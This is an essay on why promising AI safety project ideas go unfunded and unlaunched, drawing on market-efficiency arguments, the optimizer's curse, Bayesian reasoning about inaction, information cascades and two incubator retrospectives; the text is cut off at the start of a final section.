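# Why promising AI safety projects go undone

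## Why an undone project calls for an explanation

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it happens inside AI companies and universities, and some depends on charities and their philanthropic funders. People in the field often list work they would like someone to do. Many entries are project ideas, meaning proposals for an organisation, programme or piece of work that nobody is known to be carrying out. Some of the ideas that rank near the top by expected benefit also look cheap, yet nobody seems to have taken them up.

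In the recruitment notice *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of the AI governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them. The examples include better reporting of AI incidents, technology for verifying international AI treaties, and router software that would help companies detect and block attempts to steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model).

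Suppose someone estimates that the router software would cost $3 million and do $60 million worth of good. The figures are invented, but the idea is public, there are programmers who could build it, and a funder has announced that it wants to pay for work like this. If the estimate is right, why has nobody built the software? The estimate may be wrong, in which case the idea should move down the list. Or something may be stopping people, in which case it would be useful to find the obstacle and remove it.

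### What the estimate has to measure

An undone project can be less puzzling when it is judged by its cost-effectiveness, which is the expected good done per unit of money or labour after subtracting expected harm. On the invented figures, the software returns $20 of good per dollar before subtracting harm. An expected harm of $15 million, say because companies install the software and then neglect better defences, would lower the return to $15.

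Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a security firm would have built the same software two years later anyway, and the net benefit arrives evenly over ten years, then building it now adds only two years' worth of benefit, or $9 million. The return is then $3 per dollar, which may still be a good use of money but is far below 20 to 1.

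Neglectedness is how little money and labour already goes into a problem. It matters because early entrants can take the best opportunities, and because neglected work is less likely to happen without them. It is also easy to overstate, because people who say nobody is doing something often mean that nobody they know is doing it. Coefficient Giving conceded in a footnote that some of its listed gaps see some activity, though not at the scale or sophistication it wants. A reader replied beneath the notice that they had been doing related work at their own expense for years.

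### How an idea becomes a project

For a good idea to make a difference, someone must first turn it into a detailed proposal. For the router software, the proposal would have to cover which companies would install it, what traffic it would watch, and how anyone would tell whether it worked. A founder, meaning a person who takes responsibility for starting and leading the project, must then commit to it. A funder has to judge the proposal and pay for the project. Then the team has to do the work well enough to matter.

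A project can begin with a founder or with a funder. In what Coefficient Giving calls passive grantmaking, the funder investigates applications and renewals, so the founder already has a plan. In active grantmaking, its staff scope a project that would fill a gap, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and reshape the project around their own strengths and views. The notice described the results of active grantmaking as a great success but said the approach takes much more staff time.

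An idea can stop at any of these steps, and the losses multiply. If it has a 50% chance of getting from idea to proposal, and the same chance of getting from proposal to founder, from founder to funding, and from funding to competent execution, its chance of getting through all four is one in sixteen. So a long list of undone ideas is roughly what to expect, even if most of the ideas are sound and no single step is badly blocked.

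Coefficient Giving placed the main obstacle early in a project's path, saying that it and other funders do not receive promising applications for most of the activities they want to fund. This is first-hand evidence, but funders see who applies and know much less about people who drafted a plan and gave up because they expected a refusal. The claim also appeared in an advertisement for recruiters, which would naturally stress a shortage of founders.

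### Why markets correct themselves and charity mostly doesn't

The suspicion that an untouched opportunity must have something wrong with it comes from economics. Scott Alexander illustrated it on his blog Slate Star Codex with the example of a $20 bill. A bill on the pavement is a lucky find, but if one has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, there is reason to suspect a trick, because thousands of people have walked past it.

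In a liquid market, people can buy and sell quickly and in quantity. If a share worth $120 sells for $100, anyone who notices can buy it, and the buying pushes up the price until the bargain is gone. This requires many competent people looking for bargains, each able to act alone and keep what they gain. They must also find out fairly soon who was right.

A visible error can persist if even one of these conditions is missing. Traders who think a company's shares are overpriced can borrow some, sell them, and buy them back for less after the price falls, and their selling pushes the price down. Nobody can do that with an individual house, so a minority of optimists can keep bidding up house prices. Trading restrictions and fees can also let errors persist. During the 2016 American presidential election, one prediction market put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60 per cent while a larger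 one put it at 80. Buying Clinton on the first at 60 cents and Trump on the second at 20 cents would have paid a dollar whoever won, a return of 25 per cent. But American bettors could not use the larger market, and fees, taxes and a betting limit of $850 cut the expected gain from buying on the smaller one to about $30, too little to justify an afternoon's work.

Charitable work fails nearly all of these conditions. The people who benefit do not pay for it, and if treaty verification prevents a disaster, many of the people it saves will never know it helped them. No one profits by correcting neglect, either. Someone who thinks treaty verification is undervalued cannot buy an asset that will rise in price when others come to agree, as an investor can buy shares in an undervalued company. The results are also hard to observe, especially for work meant to prevent a rare event, because the event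 will probably not happen whether or not the work helped.

A gap in safety work is corrected less reliably than a mispriced share, because the correction depends on people who want to do good and happen to be looking. An undone project should therefore seem more suspicious the more people have seen the idea, could carry it out and would want to. Thousands of people meet those conditions for a share in a large company, but perhaps only a few dozen do for router software that prevents the theft of model weights, and most of them already have jobs.

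### Hard to beat, and bad at its job

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, built a general theory out of this contrast in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when a person should expect to do something unusually well. Its central distinction is between inexploitable systems and adequate ones. A system is inexploitable in some resource, such as money or fame, if an outsider cannot find a strategy that knowably gets much more of it than existing competitors do. A system is adequate if it converts one thing into another at a decent rate, such as dollars into lives saved. A system can be inexploitable and still do its supposed job badly, because everyone inside it is competing fiercely for something else.

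He illustrated this with a toy model of academic research, in which a project needs both a researcher and a grantmaker (a person who finds, assesses and recommends projects for a funder). Researchers in the model will take any clearly visible project that yields at least two citations per day of work. In the first case, the grantmakers are benevolent and will fund anything that provides a year of healthy life for $100. A project that would provide a thousand such years per dollar can still go undone if it brings no citations. But this situation is fragile, because a single researcher who cares more about health than citations will take that project, a second will take the next best, and the neglected projects will start to get done. In the second case, the grantmakers are chasing prestige. The projects then stay undone, because an altruistic researcher finds nobody to fund the work and an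 altruistic grantmaker finds nobody qualified to do it.

The model applies directly to lists of AI safety projects, because funders in that field at least say they are looking for the most good per dollar. If that fully described the situation, each gap should be fragile, and one willing founder should be enough to close it. If a gap persists anyway, a second part of the system is also failing, willing founders are scarcer than the model assumes, or the project is worth less than it seems.

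Yudkowsky sorted the causes of failure into three groups. In one, the decision-maker gains little, or loses, by deciding well. His example is the Bank of Japan, which kept money tight for years while many economists, and he himself, thought the policy was costing the country enormous sums. Slate Star Codex illustrated the central bankers' incentives with made-up scores: a boom earns them +10 under either policy, while a slump earns them 0 if they kept money tight and -10 if they loosened it. A banker who mainly wants to avoid blame will therefore keep money tight even when loosening it would probably help Japan. A grantmaker whose employer forgave missed opportunities and punished embarrassing grants would face much the same incentives, and would turn down unusual projects that deserved money.

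In the second group, somebody has the knowledge but cannot convince the people who need it. American hospitals long fed some newborns intravenously with a formula based on soybean oil, although small studies suggested that a fish-oil formula was far safer. In one comparison of 91 infants who already had liver damage, 37 per cent of those on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9 per cent of those on fish oil. Doctors who understood this could warn others, but so can anyone with a cause, and outsiders cannot easily tell which warnings are sound. Funders have the same difficulty with project proposals, because every applicant describes the work as important.

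The third group covers systems that fail in several places at once, so no single person can fix them. A new ride-hailing app, for example, needs drivers to attract passengers and passengers to attract drivers. Founders and funders can get stuck in the same way, because a capable person will not leave a job for a project without money, and a funder cannot pay for a project that has nobody to run it. Active grantmaking is one solution, because the funder's staff work on finding a founder and arranging the money at the same time.

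### The danger of the argument

Alexander complained in his review that a theory of why good opportunities go untaken comforts people who believe they have found some. He thought the book never properly answered the case for what he called the outside view, the habit of asking how often people in one's own position turn out to be right. His father used to leave every time-share presentation persuaded that he should buy, and was saved each time by remembering that nearly everyone who buys one regrets it. Yudkowsky had asked to see modest people achieve great things before he would take modesty seriously. Alexander replied that this was the wrong test, because the point of modesty is to avoid disasters. He also thought that the book reassured its readers that they were unusually rational, and that irrational readers would accept this just as readily.

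Yudkowsky's best-known success has the same weakness. His wife's winter depression had not responded to the standard light box. He searched for any trial of much brighter light, found none, and hung well over a hundred LED bulbs around their home, after which her depression mostly lifted. Readers objected that he had presented one favourable case without counting the times his contrarian judgements had failed. Another reader pointed out that somebody had already tried this and written about it online, so the idea was less new than his search suggested.

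He did warn that anyone who becomes less self-critical can invent an argument of this kind about almost anything. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, he described people who entered competitive fields without checking whether they could win there, and then failed.

Alexander is right that the theory cannot show that its user's judgement is sound. It is still useful for the narrower purpose of finding an explanation specific enough to check, such as "three qualified people looked at this and none could leave their jobs without a year's salary guaranteed". A general explanation like "the system is broken" applies equally well to every undone project, so it doesn't help with any of them.

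### Seven years without an organisation

The early history of AI safety is a case of an undone project. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and professor of computer science at San Diego State University, set out the problem in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In the abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after, and he asked whether people could guide events so as to survive. The essay drew attention. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the spread of the term "singularity" to it. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it, and 13 did.

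Yet Yudkowsky did not form the Singularity Institute, the first organisation devoted to the subject, until July 2000. Even that date is a little early, since according to *Timeline of AI safety* the institute's mission shifted over the following years from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. The delay could also be measured from 1970, when the statistician I. J. Good called for an association to discuss the dangers of machine superintelligence.

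Decades later, participants in an online forum discussed why nobody had moved sooner. One had read a Vinge novel in 1994 as a first-year student and started worrying about an AI takeover, but assumed that plenty of smarter people would be working on the problem and went into cryptography. The same participant wondered why students had ended up doing the work when established academics, including Vinge, had the credentials for it. Another answered that young outsiders usually start new fields because older researchers have more to lose. The first objected that established researchers had founded cryptography and game theory, though those were narrower and more mathematical subjects. The second participant also said, perhaps fairly, that seven years is not a long delay.

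These recollections come from a few people who ended up in the field, and nobody holds a similar discussion about the worries of 1993 that came to nothing. Still, the case shows how several obstacles can operate together. The cryptographer's story shows a failure of coordination, and the academics' absence shows a shortage of founders. Money was also short, and the investor Peter Thiel's gift of $100,000 did not arrive until 2006. It is not obvious that an earlier start would have helped, because Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager, at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI and turned to safety only around 2000.

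### Five explanations

When a promising project idea lies undone, at least one of the following is usually true, and more than one can be.

- The estimate is inflated, and the project would do less good or cost more than the person who listed it believes.
- The project carries a risk of harm that the estimate leaves out and that has put off the people who looked at it closely.
- No founder with the right abilities is both free and willing to lead it.
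- A founder is ready, but no funder will pay, or nobody has the time and knowledge to assess the proposal.
- Several people could act, but coordination fails because each waits for another or assumes that somebody else has already begun.

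## What inaction and selection say about an idea's value

A reader who comes across an undone idea usually knows that somebody scored it near the top of a list and that nobody has started it. Both facts are reasons to lower the estimate of its value, and elementary probability shows roughly by how much. Coming top of a long list can justify halving the estimate. Inaction can justify anything from almost no change to a drop from even odds to about one in eight, depending on who saw the idea and whether they could have acted on it.

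### Why the top idea disappoints

Suppose an organisation scores 300 project ideas, about as many as the research organisation Rethink Priorities once listed. Even if each score is as likely to be too low as too high, the scores at the top of the list will be too high on average, because an idea gets there partly by being good and partly by being overrated. An equally good idea that the scorers underrated ends up in the middle, where it attracts no attention.

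The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than its estimate, a tendency Smith and Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates are typically off by about 1 (a standard deviation of 1). Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will on average expect 0.85 and get zero. With 30 worthless options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

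Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option that looks best is then often the best one. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after a consultant noticed a mistake in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

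If all the scores are equally reliable, the highest-scoring idea is still the best bet on the list. The statistician Andrew Gelman stressed in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that someone can choose well and still be too optimistic about the result. That optimism matters when people use the score for other decisions, such as whether the idea clears a funding bar (the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a funder will pay) or justifies leaving a job. A contractor who wins an auction by bidding lowest has a similar problem, since the lowest bidder is probably the one who most underestimated the costs.

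### How much to take off

The standard correction assumes that the ideas' true values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the scoring errors follow another one centred on zero. It uses variances, which are standard deviations squared. The true variance measures how much the ideas really differ, and the error variance measures how much the mistakes do. With every value measured from the average idea on the list:

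corrected estimate = raw estimate × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

The fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between ideas. If that share is half, an idea that scores 4 units above average is, on average, 2 units better than average and overrated by 2 units.

If both standard deviations equal one unit, the raw scores of the 300 ideas have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 300 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best raw score should be about 4 units above the mean. Because the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and the top idea's expected true value is about 2 units above the mean. The chance that its true value is at least as high as its score is only about 1 in 300.

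The scoring was still worthwhile, because an idea picked at random has an expected value of zero on this scale. A scorer who made no mistakes would have found an idea worth about 2.9, so the flawed scoring still achieved roughly 70% of the possible value.

Changing the size of the errors, while the real differences keep a standard deviation of one, gives an uncomfortable result:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Average top score among 300 ideas | Average true value of that idea |
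|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

When people score project ideas and pick the highest-scoring one, the least careful scorer picks the project with the highest estimated value but the lowest actual value. A very high estimate from a quick exercise is therefore weaker evidence of a project's value than a fairly high estimate from a slow one.

The correction pulls an estimate towards the average of the list, which need not be zero. Suppose the router software that would protect model weights, with its invented return of $20 per dollar, ranked first on such a list. If the average idea returned $4 per dollar and each unit of score was worth another $4, the software would score 4 units above average. Halving that gap gives an expected return of $12 per dollar, which might still be excellent. Whether the idea is still worth funding depends on the funding bar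 and on how good the rest of the list is.

### When some scores are shakier than others

Some ideas on lists of AI safety projects are much harder to evaluate than others. An estimate of a training course's value can draw on the results of earlier courses, while an estimate for treaty verification depends on guesses about whether there will be a treaty. When a list mixes such projects, the one with the highest score can be a bad choice, in addition to having an inflated score.

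A reader of Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. The reader had put 45 coins in each of those nine boxes, so anyone who took the box marked 60 would get five fewer coins than from the accurately labeled box.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal ran a larger version in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulating a charity evaluator that compares 30 programmes. The programmes' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the programmes, which titotal called grounded, and 200 for the other half, which were speculative. The speculative programmes were no better on average, yet one of them had the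 highest raw score 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives.

Applying the formula reversed the result. It multiplies the grounded scores by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative programme needs an unweighted score four times as high to match a grounded one. The evaluator then chose a grounded programme 90% of the time and made the better choice in about three quarters of the runs.

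In the formula, the discount depends on how large the errors are relative to the real differences between projects, so speculative projects don't necessarily deserve a heavy one. If one class of projects has errors twice as large as another's, and its true values are also twice as spread out, both get the same discount. People who work on AI safety often think that a few projects there matter enormously and most hardly matter. If they are right, the true values are widely spread, and a high score in this field may deserve more trust than its shaky evidence suggests. But large errors would also produce a few enormous scores and many small ones, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the spread comes from errors or from real differences.

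### What the correction needs to know

Muehlhauser called the solution "rather straightforward". It applies Bayes' rule, which combines an earlier belief (the prior) with new evidence to give a revised one (the posterior). Here the prior is the distribution of true values among ideas of the same kind, and the evidence is the idea's score.

Chris Smith, who had been mainly responsible for the main cost-effectiveness analyses at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed. He argued in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the correction suits an organisation with long records of its predictions and their results. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, rarely have such records, because most philanthropic programmes haven't been rigorously measured and many of the causes are new. He borrowed the writer David Chapman's term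 "wrong-way reduction" for an apparently simple answer to a hard problem that turns out to be more troublesome than the problem itself. Such an answer often assumes something people don't usually have, which in this case is a prior.

People who lack data tend to choose a prior by intuition. Chris Smith described trying this for the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime. He first thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. An estimate that changes by a factor of 100 so quickly cannot support a careful calculation, and he thought that calling the result Bayesian made it seem more authoritative than it was.

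The approach can work where records exist. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) tested a refined correction at Meta and reported less bias than with existing methods, even when the data departed far from the model's assumptions. AI safety has no comparable stock of finished projects with measured results, and it may never have one for work meant to prevent a rare disaster.

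titotal, who favours the correction, listed further obstacles to using it on charities:

- Similar projects share sources of error. The formula treats errors as independent, so it overcorrects when they are correlated.
- The distributions may not be bell curves. If the errors have a long tail of extreme values, the curse is worse than the formula implies, and if the true values do, it is milder.
- Assessors may have discounted the estimate already. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence leans heavily on a single experiment, and titotal thought that adding another correction on top would be a mistake.

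Scores for AI safety projects can share an error. For example, every score on a list of treaty projects might assume that governments will sign a treaty on AI within five years. If they don't, all the projects are overrated. Comparing them with one another won't reveal the mistake, because it has little effect on which one ranks highest. But it matters a great deal to a funder choosing between treaty projects and something else.

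Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, preferred a looser safeguard that he called cluster thinking, which limits the weight of any single argument. In a passage that a reader quoted under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of titotal's post, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Cluster thinkers also tend to demand more evidence for stranger conclusions. This protects them against the most extreme errors but makes them less likely to consider unusual projects, which make up a large part of any list of undone ideas.

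A rough discount is better than none, though Chris Smith is right that nobody can calculate the proper one for a list of AI safety projects. Leaving the scores alone would be correct only if they contained no errors. One way to estimate the discount is to have two people score the same ideas without consulting each other. If their errors are independent and about equally large, the correlation between their scores estimates the fraction in the formula. A correlation of 0.5 would mean halving each score's distance from the average. The real discount should be somewhat larger, because two people from the same field share assumptions, and shared mistakes raise the correlation.

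It also helps to have a second assessor score the leading ideas without knowing their first scores. On the 300-idea list, the winner's second score should average around 2, after a first score of 4. That drop would not be evidence that the idea had become worse or that the second assessor was hostile. Chris Smith similarly suggested looking at an opportunity through several models, asking experts who think in different ways, and favouring projects with observable results.

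### Ten people passed it by

Suppose the funding bar is 2 units on the scale used for the 300 ideas, and an idea is good if it clears the bar and bad if it doesn't. After the correction, the top idea has a prior probability of about 50% of being good. Now suppose we learn that ten people have already considered the idea and none of them launched it.

How much this matters depends on what those people would have done. Let g be the probability that any one of them would have launched the idea if it was good, and b the probability that the same person would have launched it if it was bad. A person does nothing with probability 1 − g if the idea is good and 1 − b if it is bad. If n people decided independently, then:

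posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − g) ÷ (1 − b))ⁿ

Odds are the probability that the idea is good divided by the probability that it is bad, so a 50% prior means odds of 1. If each person would pursue a good idea with probability g = 0.20 and a bad one with probability b = 0.02, each person's inaction multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82. Inaction by ten people multiplies the odds by about 0.13, which lowers the probability that the idea is good from 50% to about 12%.

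For example, if 50 of 100 ideas are good and ten people look at all of them, somebody will launch about 45 of the good ideas and only about 9 of the bad ones. That leaves roughly 5 good ideas among the 46 undone, again about 12%. Most of the undone ideas are bad because people have already launched most of the good ones.

If all ten people are much less likely to act, with g at 0.02 and b at 0.002, the posterior is about 45%. Each person is still ten times as likely to act on a good idea as on a bad one, but most ideas of both kinds go undone, so learning that a particular idea is undone changes the estimate very little.

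The people in the second case could be just as good at judging ideas. Suppose each person recognises a good idea 80% of the time and mistakes a bad idea for a good one 8% of the time. If a quarter of them could drop their current work to start a project, g is 0.20 and b is 0.02. If only one in forty could, g is 0.02 and b is 0.002. The drop from 50% to 12% therefore depends on people's freedom to act as much as on their judgement. Inaction is strong evidence against an idea only if many capable people looked at it and could have acted.

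Asking people what they thought can therefore be far more informative than observing what they did, because inaction looks the same from outside whatever the reason for it. With the same figures, if one of the ten says that the idea is not worth doing, that alone lowers the probability from 50% to about 18%. If the person instead says that it is worth doing but that they could not leave their job, the probability rises to about 91%.

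People often know less than the formula requires, because they don't know whether anyone considered the idea at all. If there is an even chance that ten capable people looked (with g at 0.20 and b at 0.02) and an even chance that nobody did, the posterior is about 38%. A sound idea can go unnoticed for trivial reasons. In 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler's paper, Gelman and two colleagues published an independent analysis of the optimizer's curse. By his count, other papers have cited it three times in almost twenty years. He grants that Smith and Winkler's paper was better, but suspects that his own paper's title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", also contributed to its neglect. Anyone who judged the idea by that paper's few citations would have dismissed a result that was attracting attention under a catchier name.

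People can also misuse the formula by ignoring the prior or by assuming that g is always larger than b. If careful study had put an idea's probability of being good at 80%, the inaction of the ten capable people would lower it only to about 34%. And if dull but useful work puts people off while exciting bad ideas attract them, g is smaller than b and inaction is evidence for an idea. With g at 0.02 and b at 0.10, the inaction of ten people would raise a 50% probability to about 70%. It is hard to say how often AI safety is like this, but anyone who uses inaction as evidence against an idea is assuming that it usually isn't.

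### When people copy each other

The exponent n is the number of people who reached their own conclusions. If eight of the ten dropped the idea because they saw the first two drop it, n is 2, not 10. With g at 0.20 and b at 0.02, the posterior is 40% instead of 12%.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people, not just lazy ones, can copy others in this way. In an information cascade, a person's best choice is to follow earlier people's decisions whatever their own information suggests. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a model of the same mechanism in 1992.

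In the simplest version of the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private impression that is correct with probability p, and sees what earlier people decided but not what they thought. The first person follows their own impression. The second does the same if it agrees with the first person's decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both reject, the third person should reject too, even if their own impression is favourable, because the two rejections outweigh it. The fourth person can work out that the third would have rejected either way, and so learns nothing from that decision. This leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, so they also reject, as does everyone after them.

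Even when private impressions are barely better than guesses, a cascade starts within the first ten people more than 99.9% of the time. Cascades are also often wrong. If each person's impression is right with probability p, the probability that people eventually settle on the correct choice is p(p + 1) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²). When p is 70%, this is about 75%, so a good option has about a 25% chance of being permanently rejected, however many people follow. That is only slightly better than one person deciding alone, who would wrongly reject it 30% of the time. If ten people instead pooled their impressions and voted, with a coin toss to break ties, they would be wrong about 10% of the time.

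An observer who doesn't notice the copying can badly misjudge an idea. In this model, an idea that started with a 50% chance of being good has about a 25% chance after two rejections in a row, and further rejections don't lower it. Someone who treated ten such rejections as independent judgements would put the chance at about 1 in 5,000.

Bikhchandani and colleagues used their own submission to a journal as an example. A referee who hears that another journal has rejected a paper will lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections will lean further. Since one acceptance ends the process, only a cascade of rejections can form. Similarly, a project idea leaves the list once somebody launches it, so if people have been copying one another's decisions about an idea that is still on the list, they have been copying rejections.

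The comparison is imperfect because people in the model see all the earlier decisions in order, while someone who comes across an undone project idea usually sees none. If that person assumes that others examined the idea and rejected it, and the next person assumes the same, the idea can get a reputation for being bad even though nobody has assessed it and the correct value of n is zero.

Cascades rest on so little information, though, that in the model a small amount of new public evidence can reverse one. People also recover from early mistakes if they can see one another's reasons as well as their decisions, because each person then adds to what everyone knows, even when they go along with the majority. The same economists, joined by Omer Tamuz, reviewed thirty years of later work in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2024) and noted that cascades can block learning completely.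 For a list of project ideas, a short note from each person who passed, explaining why, would be much more useful than a count of how many did.

### If everybody trusted inaction

A prospective founder who dismisses an idea because nobody has done it saves a lot of time by relying on the judgement of everyone who came before. If every founder did this, nobody would examine undone ideas, and there would be no judgement to rely on.

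Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, found the same contradiction in financial markets. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about a risky asset's return, or they can look at its price, which informed traders push up on good news and down on bad news. If the price reflected everything informed traders knew, nobody would pay for information. The price would then contain no information, and somebody could profit by paying for it again if the cost was low enough. So the market can't be stable when information is costly and prices reflect all of it.

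The contradiction disappears if prices are noisy. When a price rises, uninformed traders cannot tell whether somebody has good news or the supply of the asset has fallen. Informed traders therefore keep part of their advantage, and enough people pay for information to make the price a useful but incomplete guide. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for a case with normally distributed returns and traders with the same attitude to risk, and they presented the wider claims as conjectures. The basic contradiction does not depend on these assumptions.

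Inaction is a noisy signal of a project idea's value, and much of the noise comes from people's circumstances. An idea may be undone because the people who considered it found a flaw or because they were busy. An outsider cannot tell which, so it is worth checking.

Investigating an idea can be worthwhile even when it will probably fail. Suppose a few weeks of investigation cost $10,000 and reliably reveal whether an idea is good, and that a good idea would produce a net benefit of $1 million. At a 12% chance of success, the investigation is worth about $120,000 before subtracting its cost. It would break even at a 1% chance. Real investigations are less reliable than this, but at 12% the expected benefit is twelve times the cost, so an investigation could be wrong fairly often and still be worthwhile.

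In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices become less informative as information becomes more expensive, because fewer people buy it. Nobody profits from correcting neglect in charity, so many worthwhile checks on project ideas never happen, and founders who take inaction to mean an idea is bad are likely to give up too early.

The calculation supports investigating an idea, which is a much smaller commitment than launching it. Some of the ten people may have held back because they saw a danger. A founder who launches without checking for one could cause the harm they avoided. This is known as the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many people able to act does something harmful that the others had rightly left alone.

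## What happened when teams tried to launch projects from lists of ideas

Two teams have investigated many undone ideas and tried to turn the best into organisations. Neither launched many, and both published frank accounts of the stages at which ideas were dropped. One team worked in 2020–21 and the other in 2023, so their remarks about money and founders describe conditions that have since changed.

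### Fifteen ideas and no launch

From April 2020 to May 2021, Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tested ways to help new organisations start. Longtermists put great weight on how present actions affect the distant future. The project was open to work on AI, engineered pandemics and other threats to that future, as well as services for the longtermist community. The team spent about $300,000 and two person-years on it, with grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

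The organizers first looked for people, using a survey in June 2020. It drew more than 250 replies from people who thought they were, or might become, longtermist entrepreneurs. Fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. Respondents complained about access to funding, but in 40 later interviews, most people said a lack of money wasn't holding them back, though some didn't know how to get funding without the right contacts.

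That autumn, ten people joined a part-time fellowship and spent ten weeks looking for ideas and testing them, with weekly coaching. One dropped out, and the other nine ended up as two pairs and five individuals. Five of these seven applied for seed money of up to $100,000. A panel rejected two and made offers to three, but only one had accepted by the time the organisers wrote their retrospective. He received $53,000 to spend six months researching physical safeguards, such as cleaner indoor air and preparation for earthquakes or nuclear war. The fellowship cost about $80,000 and took 1,300 hours of staff and adviser time.

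A reader asked whether larger offers would have changed the other recipients' minds. The project's team replied that the panel had set aside more than $300,000 and that money had not been the constraint. The offers were small because the plans were open-ended and the panel was unsure what the recipients would do. The project had willing founders and money, but the funders didn't trust the founders to succeed without supervision. The organisers conceded that their enthusiasm had kept them from challenging the fellows on the limits of their expertise.

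In spring 2021 they started from the ideas instead, picking 15 from a compilation of public and private lists. Most entries on those lists had between one sentence and a few paragraphs of explanation. For each idea they looked for a "patron", a respected member of the effective altruism community who could advise on it, and then approached possible founders. Only one of the 15 ideas got as far as having its patron assess candidates.

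Of the potential patrons they contacted, 80% were interested at first. But 44% decided that the timing was wrong, and 22% became less enthusiastic as they discussed the details. The pilot had only 15 ideas, so 22% is probably no more than four people. Still, because of the optimizer's curse, we would expect people to lose enthusiasm on closer inspection for ideas picked because they looked good in outline.

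Possible founders were more receptive. The team contacted 50 people, and about 45 replied. Eleven were happy to advise and 12 applied to lead a project. The team found at least some promising candidates for each idea, even where the work needed specialised experience. Applying is much easier than leaving a job, so perhaps only a few of the 12 would have gone on to lead a project. But most of them had presumably not planned to start these projects until somebody asked, so their earlier inaction was weak evidence against the ideas.

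The other 14 ideas went no further, for several reasons. Some patrons lost interest. Some ideas needed more development, or more support than the team could promise without knowing how long it would exist. In some cases the team concluded that nobody should pursue the idea for several years, or that it needed a research project before an entrepreneur could take it on. The organisers gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the 14 failed because of weaknesses in the idea rather than in the incubator.

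They found that almost no idea on the existing lists was both fleshed out and broadly supported. They had expected experts to name some obvious top-priority projects, but most of the people they spoke to said the best idea depended on who was available to carry it out.

Ideas are hard to score in the abstract because their value depends on who carries them out. Router software that protects model weights might be worth $60 million if a respected security engineer builds it, and almost nothing if no AI company would trust the founders with access to its network. A score given before the founder is known is at best an average over the possible founders.

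The project itself closed for lack of leaders. One of its three leaders left for another job, one went to graduate school, and the third did not want to run it alone. They attributed this mostly to personal circumstances, but added that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

### Was it too cautious about beginners?

A reader who signed as An1lam, writing partly on behalf of another critic, thought the organisers had drawn the wrong lesson. There would be less need for an incubator if plenty of people already had experience of both longtermism and entrepreneurship, so it made little sense to require that experience. As far as the critic knew, the founders of GiveWell and of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, had never started anything similar before. The critic also suspected that the organisers were using downside risk to justify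 extreme precaution. Funders could instead back any project with a positive expected value, or make sure their portfolio as a whole had one.

Leung agreed that developing inexperienced people was the point. She had meant only that few of them were ready to found a substantial organisation straight away, so the team now favoured a community for entrepreneurs and a "foundry" that would bring people in-house. She wanted founders to show that they had thought carefully about risk, and worried more that they would think about it too little than too much. But she would support a project with some risk if its expected value was still high and the founder had sensible ways to reduce the danger. The critic replied that they disagreed much less than it had seemed.

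The examples of successful first-time founders are weaker evidence than they seem, because they leave out the first-time founders who failed. The fellowship is also inconclusive. Its organisers admitted that they had overlooked the fellows' limits, which suggests they were, if anything, too generous to beginners, but the funders were so cautious that hardly any fellows got the chance to prove the funders wrong. Another reader, who had previously warned about accidental harm, mostly agreed with the critic and cared more about being able to shut down a harmful project than about preventing every bad start. Small grants with frequent reviews give funders a way to shut projects down, and some funders already preferred them.

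### Three hundred ideas and one founding team

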